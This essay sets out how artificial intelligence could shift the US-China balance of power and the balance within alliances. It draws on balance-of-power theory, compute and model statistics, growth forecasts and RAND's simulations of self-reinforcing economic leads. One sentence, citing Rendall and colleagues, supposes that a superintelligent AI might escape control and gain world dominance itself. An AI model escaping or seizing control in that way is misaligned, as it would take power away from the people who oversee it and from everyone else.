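# AI and the balance of power between great powers and their alliances

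## What a balance of power is and what would make it stable

The balance of power is the distribution of capabilities among the strongest states. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change that distribution because AI systems do a growing share of scientific and engineering work, including work with military uses, and because the United States and China have most of the resources needed to build the best systems. Scholars disagree about whether this change will make relations between the great powers, and within their alliances, more or less stable. Some of the disagreement is about the technology, but much of it comes from loose use of words like "power" and "stability". In *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, Chang (2025) found that the existing debate lacked both precise concepts and data.

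### Power, balance and balancing

Political scientists use "power" to mean either material resources or influence. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) distinguishes the two. Resources are population, territory, raw materials, economic output, armed force, and institutions competent enough to use them. Influence is control over what happens. A state can have plenty of resources and little influence. The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with far more resources than the Taliban, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Governments ultimately want influence, but it is hard to measure in advance, so most theorists start with resources and then ask how much influence they produce.

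"Balance of power" is ambiguous too. When it means a distribution of power, that distribution need not be even. Theorists describe it by counting "poles", states that each hold an especially large share of the world's resources and are strong in every main category of them. By the usual count, which Ikenberry and colleagues follow, the world had four or more poles before 1945 (multipolarity), two by about 1950 (bipolarity) and one by the 1990s (unipolarity).

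States "balance" when they build up their own strength, or join with others, to stop one state from dominating. According to balance-of-power theory, concentrated power regularly provokes this response. That claim is open to doubt because scholars still argue over whether any state balanced against the United States after the Soviet collapse, when it had a larger lead over its rivals than any other state in modern history.

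### A stable balance and a stable peace

"Stability" has been even harder to define. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* traces how Kenneth Waltz changed his definition of the word. Waltz founded neorealism, the school that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. In 1964 he called a system stable if it lasted and adjusted peacefully. By 1979 he required only that it last, and in 1993 he wrote that it had been a mistake to conflate peace and stability. William Wohlforth then included peace in the definition again, and Monteiro stopped using the word.

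Here, a stable balance means that no state is on course to dominate the rest, and a stable peace means that no state expects to gain by starting a war. AI could produce either without the other.

Peace can continue, perhaps for a long time, after a balance of power has gone. Suppose AI lets one country's economy grow several times faster than any other's for a decade, and the country spends the proceeds on military forces that no other can match. Other countries would not attack it because they would fail, and they would give way to it, so it would have no need to attack them.

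Suppose instead that two countries stay level in AI year after year, and that each has systems that could blind the other's radars and paralyse its command networks in the first hour of a war, provided the other had not already struck. The balance is stable in the sense that neither country is on course to dominate. But each would do better by striking first and knows that the other would too, so a false alarm might be enough to start a war.

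### Which distribution is safest

Waltz argued that a balance of power is most stable with two roughly equal great powers. He started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them, which leaves each to look after itself. With only two great powers, each knows whom to watch and can respond to the other's gains by its own efforts. With more than two, states also depend on alliances, and greater uncertainty makes competition more complicated, as Waltz (2000) restated in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*. With only one, nothing restrains the leader, so the others have reason to fear it and to restore a balance. Waltz therefore expected American primacy to be brief.

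Deutsch and Singer (1964), by contrast, expected war to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two great powers towards many, partly because a state that has to watch several rivals can direct less hostility at any one of them.

Power transition theory contradicts Waltz on equality, because it holds that war is most likely around the point where a challenger catches up with the dominant state. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1980) traces the danger to the different growth rates of these two states, the most powerful in the world. The dominant state has arranged the world's rules to suit itself, and a weak state that dislikes those rules can do nothing about them. But if the weak state grows faster than the leader, it can eventually hope to win a war over the rules, and the leader can see its advantage running out.

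In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth argued that a world with a single dominant power is both durable and peaceful, for three reasons. No other state can expect to beat the leader in a war or a long rivalry, so states stop competing for first place, which was a major cause of past wars. The leader has the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that calm regional rivalries. Second-rank states side with the leader as long as they would lose too much by opposing it.

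Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but disputes the broader conclusion that unipolarity is peaceful. The leading power can still fight weaker states, and weaker states can fight one another if the leading power loses interest. The United States was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989. Those two decades make up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country has spent at war. This record weakens the claim that unipolarity is peaceful in general, but it is less relevant to war between great powers, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. It also covers only American wars, so it cannot show whether the world as a whole fought more.

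There is little evidence for any of these theories. The case for two equal powers relies heavily on the Cold War, but both sides also had nuclear weapons then, and nobody can test whether it would have been as stable without them. The only evidence for one dominant power comes from a few decades under one country, and Monteiro concedes that this period is too short to test such a theory.

### What a lead in AI would mean

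A country can lead in AI by having the most compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. It can also lead by having the best frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or by being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. By most accounts neither exists yet, but most of the dramatic claims about AI and world power concern them.

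Suppose the United States pulls well ahead of China in AI and turns the lead into wider economic and military strength. If Waltz is right, this is destabilising, because China, and perhaps others, will try hard to catch up or will combine against the United States. If Organski and Kugler are right, a widening gap is reassuring, and the danger is that China closes it. American controls on chip exports, which aim to slow Chinese AI, would therefore threaten peace on the first theory and contribute to it on the second.

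However, neither camp gives a reason to expect stability from a narrow lead that could change hands. For Waltz, two equal powers must be able to see that they are equal, while for Wohlforth, the leader must be so far ahead in every main category of power that a challenge looks pointless. A lead of a few months in one technology, which nobody measures very well, seems to meet neither condition.

Monteiro distinguishes a unipolar world from a hegemonic one. In a unipolar world, other states keep real freedom of action, and some of them, chiefly those with nuclear weapons, can still deter the leader. In a hegemonic world, the leader can control how every other state behaves abroad, so anarchy has ended and the theories above, which are about competition under anarchy, no longer apply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think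 a state with superintelligence might reach that position, unless the AI escapes control and reaches it instead. Wohlforth's argument for a strong leader therefore does not automatically apply to an all-powerful one, because part of what kept the unipolar decades tolerable for Russia and China was that they could still defend themselves.

### The security dilemma and alliances

States can end up in a dangerous race even if none of them wants to dominate. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe, so they arm too, and the first state is no better off than before. This problem, called the security dilemma, is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and with AI the two are hard to tell apart. A data centre that trains a model for drug research could also train one to find flaws in another country's power grid, and it would look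 the same from a satellite. Rendall and colleagues add that the mere possibility of world dominance for whoever reaches superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma, whether or not such dominance is achievable.

Alliances can greatly change the balance of power because they let states pool their power. In the figures that Ikenberry and colleagues give for 2006, the United States produced 46 percent of the combined output of seven major powers. Together with its allies Japan, Germany, France and Britain, it produced about 87 percent, while China and Russia together produced roughly 13 percent. China's economy has grown enormously since then, so these shares are out of date, but they show how much the balance can depend on which states count as being on the same side.

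An alliance's combined power depends on its members keeping their promises. Allies worry about abandonment, in which a partner deserts them, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a fight. AI adds a practical difficulty because an ally that uses a frontier model over a network loses it entirely if the owner closes the connection, whereas an ally that has bought fighter aircraft at least keeps the aircraft.

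### Who holds what in 2026

The United States is far ahead in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, puts 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China as of October 2026, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives 75 and 15 percent for May 2025, but it measures the performance of clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), so the difference between the two sets of figures does not show a fall in China's share. The Chinese figures are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI considers their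 role now marginal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe's AI data centres to reach only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

The gap in models is much smaller. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the flagship model Anthropic had released two months earlier in one popular ranking. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the remaining lag at a few months. By Segal's count, the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. Segal also notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers,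 while the United States attracts the best of them. That attraction may be weakening. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89 percent drop in the movement of AI talent to the United States.

Segal calls the AI world bipolar, which fits the ranking of countries. One country clearly leads in compute, but two are nearly equal in models, and Wohlforth and Waltz disagree about these two distributions. Neither distribution shows how much influence Washington gets from American resources. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed that a developer may refuse what its government asks. The hardware also depends on a foreign company, since Taiwan's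 TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### How AI could change the balance

There are five main routes from AI to a different balance of power, and they need not all push the same way.

- Growth. If AI raises productivity faster in one country than in others, that country will in time have more of everything else that counts as power. Uneven growth is also the oldest explanation for great-power war, going back to Thucydides.
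- Arms. AI can improve weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks directly, without waiting for the economy to grow, and it can shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis.
- Nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work. That would threaten second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, on which the weaker side's safety depends. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts.
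- Expectations. Governments act on what they think is coming. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two rivals may each believe they would win a war. A state that foresees its own decline may also doubt any promise of restraint from the rising one, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.
- Access among allies. A country that controls the best systems can share them, ration them or withhold them, and its partners become stronger or weaker accordingly. The American cutoff of foreign access in June 2026 made this a practical question for allied governments.

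## How AI productivity becomes national power

The argument that AI will shift the balance of power through economic growth has three steps: AI raises output per worker, it does so more in some countries than in others, and the countries that gain most can turn the extra output into armed force and influence abroad. The argument fails if any step is wrong, and each has serious critics.

### How much AI adds to output

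Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of all work that AI will take over or speed up by the saving on that work. Their results differ widely because they use different numbers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of American work tasks and that firms will profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks, on which firms save 27 percent of their labour costs. Productivity then rises by at most 0.71 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

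Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek instead suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so productivity across the economy would rise by 18 percent, about twenty-five times Acemoglu's figure. They also expect faster innovation to add a percentage point to growth every year.

Most of the other forecasts fall in between. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in American total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Goldman Sachs expects a gain of almost 1.5 points a year in labour productivity over the decade after firms have widely adopted AI.

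Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected by AI is probably too low by now. It rests on a 2023 assessment of what AI could do, and the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years, according to figures in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The assumption of slow adoption may hold up better, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology.

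The Council, which advises the US president, asks in this January 2026 report whether AI will widen the gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It makes no forecast of its own but lists nine estimates by others of how much AI will raise GDP, from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. For comparison, it cites an estimate that the IT revolution raised American GDP by about 14 percent. The nine estimates are not all independent. As Cunningham notes, the paper behind one of the highest, a gain of 20 to 45 percent in ten years, assumed a productivity boost taken from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors.

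AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and the Council suggests that this already rules out the lowest estimates. The argument is weak because Acemoglu was estimating productivity, and a new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. The Council concedes in a footnote that the 1.3 percent comes before any productivity gains.

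Nearly all these forecasts assume that people will keep doing most of the work. If AI could do all of it, growth would be much faster. Korinek and Donghyun Suh find growth of about 18 percent a year if AI automates all work within twenty years. A model from Epoch AI gives 30 percent a year by 2035, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that this is not a personal prediction. The Council excludes AGI from its report, and so leaves out the case in which AI would change the balance of power most.

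### Inventing a technology or spreading it

AI will change the relative sizes of economies only if it speeds up growth more in some than in others, and there is some evidence that it will. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. It expects gains up to 50 percent smaller in several other G7 countries, which have smaller finance and IT industries and may adopt AI more slowly. The International Monetary Fund expects a productivity gain of only about 1 percent over five years in Europe, and finds that regulation could reduce that gain by nearly a third. These estimates compare the United States with its allies. The argument about the United States and China relies more on history, which scholars interpret in two ways.

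According to the leading-sector account, each technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. The country that makes the breakthroughs in these industries dominates them for a time, earns something like monopoly profits, and overtakes its rivals.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy gains the most power from it, even if another country invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other new technologies. Most of the gain comes from ordinary firms in ordinary industries, so a country needs many engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. The technology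 may take decades to raise productivity.

Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions:

- Britain led the first because it spread mechanisation across many industries. Mechanics' institutes, which held lectures in the evenings, helped to train the people who did it.
- In the second, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.
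- In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s. Computers nevertheless spread faster and further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s, and Japan never caught up.

The British case does little to decide between the accounts, because Britain also dominated the leading industries of the time. Germany and Japan are better tests, because both led in key industries but neither became the leading economy. The theory of great-power competition therefore rests mostly on these two cases, although Ding also finds support in a statistical comparison of more countries.

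In Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a round of reviews with a reply by Ding, David Kang also objects to the Japanese case, arguing that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its GDP reached 71 percent of the American level and its GDP per person about 85 percent. Both points can be right. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed more than about twice American output per person to become the larger economy, and its failure to do so needs no technological explanation. But population doesn't explain why Japan stopped gaining on American productivity. That does require a technological explanation,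 and slow diffusion may be part of it.

Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, which limits the theory's use for prediction. Ding points to attempts to identify them from patents by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers and replicating itself. Ding's theory depends on a shortage of engineers who can fit a technology to each firm's needs. If AI systems could do that work themselves, a country with few engineers could adopt AI quickly, and the decades-long lag might shrink to years.

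The United States currently has the advantage under both accounts. In the leading-sector account, national power depends on dominating the AI industry. The Council reports $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, though it also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. People who see China as ahead tend to cite its research spending, papers and patents. In the diffusion account, national power depends on software skills and the use of AI by ordinary firms, and Ding judged the United States better placed there too.

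The accounts differ on what could reverse this. A Chinese lead in frontier models would be decisive on the first account and fairly unimportant on the second, the diffusion account. On that account, China could pull ahead with models several months old if its factories, hospitals and local governments used them more thoroughly than American ones used the latest. This is also why Ding thinks Washington worries too much about innovations leaking to China and too little about continuing to admit the Chinese students who add to America's supply of engineers.

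The data on adoption are patchy. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) cites Microsoft figures, apparently for the first half of 2025, showing that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese people used AI tools. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the American share had risen to 31.3 percent by the first quarter of 2026. That was well above the world figure of 17.8 percent, but the United States ranked only 21st, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 percent.

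The Chinese figure deserves little confidence. Microsoft estimates usage from activity on its own platforms, including more than a billion Windows devices, and then adjusts for people who use other devices. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the estimate more uncertain. If many Chinese people use domestic apps on their phones, the estimate depends mostly on the adjustment.

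These figures also count anyone who used an AI product in the period, whereas Ding's theory concerns changes in production. Adoption rates among American businesses depend heavily on the definition. The Council reports that 45 percent of businesses paid for an AI subscription, but only about 10 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent in 2023. The share of firms using AI in production is closer to what the theory describes, and a Chinese equivalent would be much more useful for assessing the rivalry than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

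Microsoft (2026) found that adoption of the Chinese model DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was growing quickly in Africa with help from partners such as Huawei. Adoption abroad may bring China influence, but it does not make Chinese workers more productive.

### What a growth gap does in twenty years

A lasting difference in growth rates compounds, so even a small yearly gap becomes large over time. If two economies start out equal and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will be about 22 percent larger after twenty years (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). If it grows 3.8 points faster, it will be about twice as large (1.038²⁰ ≈ 2.1).

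The figure of 3.8 points comes from the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary futures for one economy, built mostly on American data. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can make more of them by buying compute. Output in the two worlds is:

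Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many workers each agent is worth. Sytsma sets α, which determines how much capital contributes to output, at 0.35. In Tool World, L grows only as fast as the population. In Agent World, N grows with the stock of compute, and compute gets 15 percent cheaper each year until it reaches a floor. More agents produce more output, and part of that output buys compute to run still more agents. Agents also do research, which raises A.

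The right values for many of the model's inputs are unknown, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different ones. An agent's output ranged from that of one worker to that of ten, and the number of agents that a unit of compute could run varied a thousandfold. From 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, which gives the 3.8-point gap. The median gap was 2.6 points, and Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of runs. The number of agents per unit of compute affected the gap most, and Sytsma classes its range as highly speculative.

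RAND reports that Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, although a growth gap of 3.8 points should make it only twice as large. The difference almost certainly comes from averaging across runs. Suppose there were two runs, one with no gap and one with a gap of 7.6 points, for an average of 3.8. Agent World's economy would end up the same size as Tool World's in the first run and 4.3 times as large in the second, for an average of about 2.7 times as large. Compounding gives the fast runs extra weight, and in some of RAND's runs Agent World ended up larger by several orders of magnitude. The median gap better represents a typical run, in which Agent World's economy ends up about two-thirds larger.

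Ding puts China's GDP at around 65 percent of American GDP. Starting from there, and supposing that the two countries would otherwise grow at the same rate, different gaps would have these effects by the end of twenty years:

| Yearly growth gap | Faster grower's relative gain | China's GDP as a share of US GDP if the US grows faster | The same if China grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's whole gain, to one country only) | 1% | 64% | 66% |
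| 1 point | 22% | 53% | 79% |
| 2.6 points (Sytsma's median) | 67% | 39% | 109% |
| 3.8 points (Sytsma's mean) | 111% | 31% | 137% |

The AI growth that Acemoglu estimates would hardly affect the balance of power, even if one country got all of it. A one-point gap would shift the balance, but slowly enough for governments to anticipate it. Only the RAND gaps would change which economy is larger, and only if one great power had autonomous agents for twenty years while the other had only AI tools.

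That seems unlikely when Chinese models trail American ones by months. RAND's model also assumes that AI is safe, the economy adjusts without friction and politics does not interfere, so its results are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. A large gap could instead arise from a difference in compute. In the model, the share of output that a country invests in compute is among the strongest influences on growth, so two countries with equally good agents could still grow at very different rates if one could run many times more of them. The United States has about seven times China's compute. Whether such a lead would last or reinforce itself is a separate question.

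### How much of the output a state can use

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that gross measures such as GDP exaggerate the power of populous countries. These countries have to spend much of what they produce on providing for and policing their own people, and can use only what remains to compete with other states. Britain, for example, defeated China in the First Opium War even though China's economy was larger.

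Beckley approximates these net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. Ding endorses this measure in the exchange with Kang, in reply to the idea that China needs only a quarter of American efficiency to catch up. China has 65 percent of American GDP and four times the people, so its GDP per person is about 16 percent of America's and its score is only about a tenth of America's. Japan's score at its peak was about 60 percent of America's.

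Those two scores also show the measure's limits. They imply that Japan in the early 1990s was six times as close to matching American power as China is now, which few people would accept given how much more China has invested in its armed forces. The measure is a better guide to what a state could afford to build than to what it has chosen to build.

For a given population, Beckley's measure rises with the square of output, so a country whose economy doubles relative to its rival's quadruples its relative score. A country that leads in AI-driven growth would therefore gain more on this measure than on GDP. But even if China's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than America's for twenty years, which would make its GDP well over a third larger, its score would still be slightly less than half of America's.

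AI could raise some of the costs that Beckley wants to subtract and lower others. The first of Beckley's costs is that of producing the output, which includes the heavy investment an AI boom needs. In RAND's simulations, spending on new compute can reach 10 percent of GDP. Money spent on data centres is not available for ships or foreign aid until the investment pays off. The 1.3 percent that the Council credits to AI investment is a cost of this kind, so it is poor evidence of added power.

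The costs of welfare and domestic security are harder to predict. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation, wages fall by about 85 percent while output rises sharply. A government would then have to support most of its people or face their anger. Many governments also depend on taxing wages, so they would need new ways to tax the machines' owners. On the other hand, AI could lower the cost of caring for an ageing population and the cost of surveillance, which would help authoritarian states that spend heavily on watching their citizens.

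AI-driven growth would reduce the burden of a large population only if citizens' needs grew more slowly than the economy. Suppose one country produces 100 units and spends 5 on basic needs, while another produces 65 but has four times the people and so spends 20. The second country has 45 units left to the first's 95, or 47 percent as much. If AI triples output in both while basic needs cost the same as before, the second has 175 left to the first's 295, or 59 percent. A large population would then be less of a disadvantage, and GDP would be a better guide to power. But if citizens demand pensions and health care that grow in step with output, the ratio stays at 47 percent and Beckley's objection is no weaker than before.

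## Whether an early economic lead in AI lasts or widens

The first country to have a new technology usually benefits for a time, then loses its lead as others buy, copy or improve on the technology. Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery this way, despite trying to keep it. Some economists and forecasters think AI could be different, because AI can help develop better AI and the income from AI can pay for more of it.

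### When a lead becomes decisive

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026) distinguishes temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones. A first-mover advantage is a time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens by its own effects until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter.

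Whether the economic gap between two countries is growing or shrinking matters more than its size. A country with five times its rival's income has only a first-mover advantage if the gap is closing, while a country 10 percent ahead may have a decisive economic advantage if each year's lead adds to the next. A decisive economic advantage does not by itself amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate every other state, because a much poorer country may still be able to defend itself.

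### The RAND model

Sytsma models a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how much a unit of labour, human or artificial, can produce. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses, and the hardware gap is the difference in how much AI labour each economy's chips, data centres and power supply could run. Each gap is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times the follower's.

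In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

Technology: x′ = φ + ax + β × min(z, h)

Deployment: z′ = ξ + bz + ρx − τ × max(0, z − h)

Hardware: h′ = ψ + ch + μy

Here x, z and h are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y is the resulting gap in income per person. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which is an outside advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades.

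The numbers a, b and c describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. A negative number means that the gap tends to close, for instance because the follower copies the leader's methods or builds its own data centres. In the simulations b and c are always negative, but a can be positive. A positive a would mean that better AI speeds up AI research enough for a technology lead to widen on its own, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

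The other terms link the gaps. Using AI more widely produces data and experience that improve the technology (β), but only as far as the hardware can support that use, so the equation uses the smaller of z and h. Better technology makes wider use worthwhile (ρ). When deployment exceeds what the hardware can support, the shortage holds deployment back (τ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

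The income gap is y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where k is the gap in ordinary capital such as factories and machines. If investment responds quickly, capital grows in step with productivity and the income gap becomes simply x + z. If hardware runs short, h takes the place of z. The speed of investment and the supply of hardware together give four cases:

| | Ample hardware | Hardware runs short |
|---|---|---|
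| Fast investment | The lead widens if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | The lead widens if extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same test decides whether the lead widens, but the income gap opens later | The lead widens if hardware and capital build up faster than the follower catches up |

A country can move from one case to another. A leader that deploys AI very quickly, for example, may use up its spare chips.

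### A worked example

With ample hardware, fast investment and no remaining head start, only two equations matter. Suppose that each gap decays at 0.14 a year, which would halve it in about five years if nothing else were going on:

x′ = −0.14x + βz

z′ = −0.14z + ρx

If the leader starts 22 percent ahead in both technology and deployment (x = z = 0.2), it is 49 percent richer. When β and ρ are both 0.10, each gap loses 14 percent of its size every year and regains 10 percent of the other gap's size. Both gaps therefore shrink by about 4 percent a year, and after twenty years the leader is only 20 percent richer. When β and ρ are both 0.18, each gap regains more than it loses and grows by about 4 percent a year, which makes the leader 2.4 times as rich after twenty years.

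Neither gap can grow on its own, so cutting either link would make both die out. The lead widens only if β × ρ is greater than the product of the two decay rates, 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. In the shrinking example β × ρ is 0.0100, and in the growing one it is 0.0324. This agrees with the stability conditions in Appendix A of Sytsma's report, which state that a lead dies out if a + b is negative and ab − βρ is positive. In both examples a + b is −0.28, but ab − βρ is 0.0096 in the shrinking example and −0.0128 in the growing one.

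The test depends on the product of the links' strengths, so one strong link is not enough to keep the lead from shrinking. Even if learning from deployment were as strong as 0.36, the lead would still shrink if better technology did little to widen deployment (ρ = 0.05).

The growing lead is decisive by definition, but it grows slowly. The leader would need about sixty years to become a hundred times as rich, and events outside the model could intervene in that time. The leader would also run short of chips, because with μ and c in the middle of Sytsma's ranges, the hardware gap would settle at less than two-fifths of the deployment gap. The leader would then learn less from deployment, and its lead would start to shrink by about 6 percent a year.

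### What the simulations can support

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and investment speed. These are the results after twenty years for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Lead dying out | Lead widening, below 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
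|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly changed how often the lead widened. Slow investment mostly delayed the result.

The 100-fold threshold only identifies extreme cases and is not part of the definition of a decisive advantage. To reach it from parity in twenty years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. A leader at the threshold that spent 10 percent of its output on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire GDP. When the lead widened but stayed below the threshold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer at year 20.

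These shares should not be read as probabilities, because most of the divergence follows from the range chosen for *a*, the effect of a technology lead on itself. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws were positive, and a positive value always makes the lead widen. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive *a* reached that gap, 80 through reinvestment of income in hardware and 2 through the loop between technology and deployment alone.

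The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either. If both gaps decay at 0.14 a year, the lead keeps widening while hardware is ample for about nine in ten random pairs of β and ρ.

The top of the range for a has a calculation behind it. AI software has been improving by about 1.4 log points a year, which means doubling every six months. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays out of the follower's reach:

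0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The quarter is an assumption, although the dispute is about how much followers can copy. The calculation gives a fixed number of log points by which the gap grows each year, which makes it the same kind of term as φ. But Sytsma uses it as the coefficient a, which multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster the larger it gets. The two approaches give the same growth only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's (x = 1). Beyond that, the simulated gap grows faster than the underlying estimate supports.

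Sytsma also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, with each AI worker counting as 1 to 16 people, so a shortage of people never limits output. An AI worker counts as 16 people if it works about four times as many hours as a person and gets four times as much done per hour. If some work still required people, extra AI would add less to output and the feedback would be weaker, but this weakening would fade as AI came to do most of the work.

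The follower also catches up at a constant rate in the model. If a bigger gap made copying more rewarding, as it often has, the lead would level off at some large but finite size. The model has only two blocs, with no alliances, wars or explicit trade in goods, and its AI systems reliably do what their operators want.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use. For each run that had ended in a 100-fold gap, Sytsma applied one of them from the point when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

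| Policy, starting at a 5-fold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, a negative | 100-fold gap avoided, a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 30% | 3% |
| Strong denial | 93% | 12% |
| Weak containment | 10% | 0.3% |
| Strong containment | 19% | 0.8% |

If a technology lead reinforces itself, even strong denial at this stage usually only delays the outcome, by a little over a year on average. Acting earlier raised denial's success rate to about a quarter.

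Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention matters more than its strength. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing research better than those without it. In the runs without it, strong denial was three times as successful as weak denial at the same 5-fold gap, and strong denial worked about as well whether the follower started early or somewhat later. These figures come from only about 80 runs.

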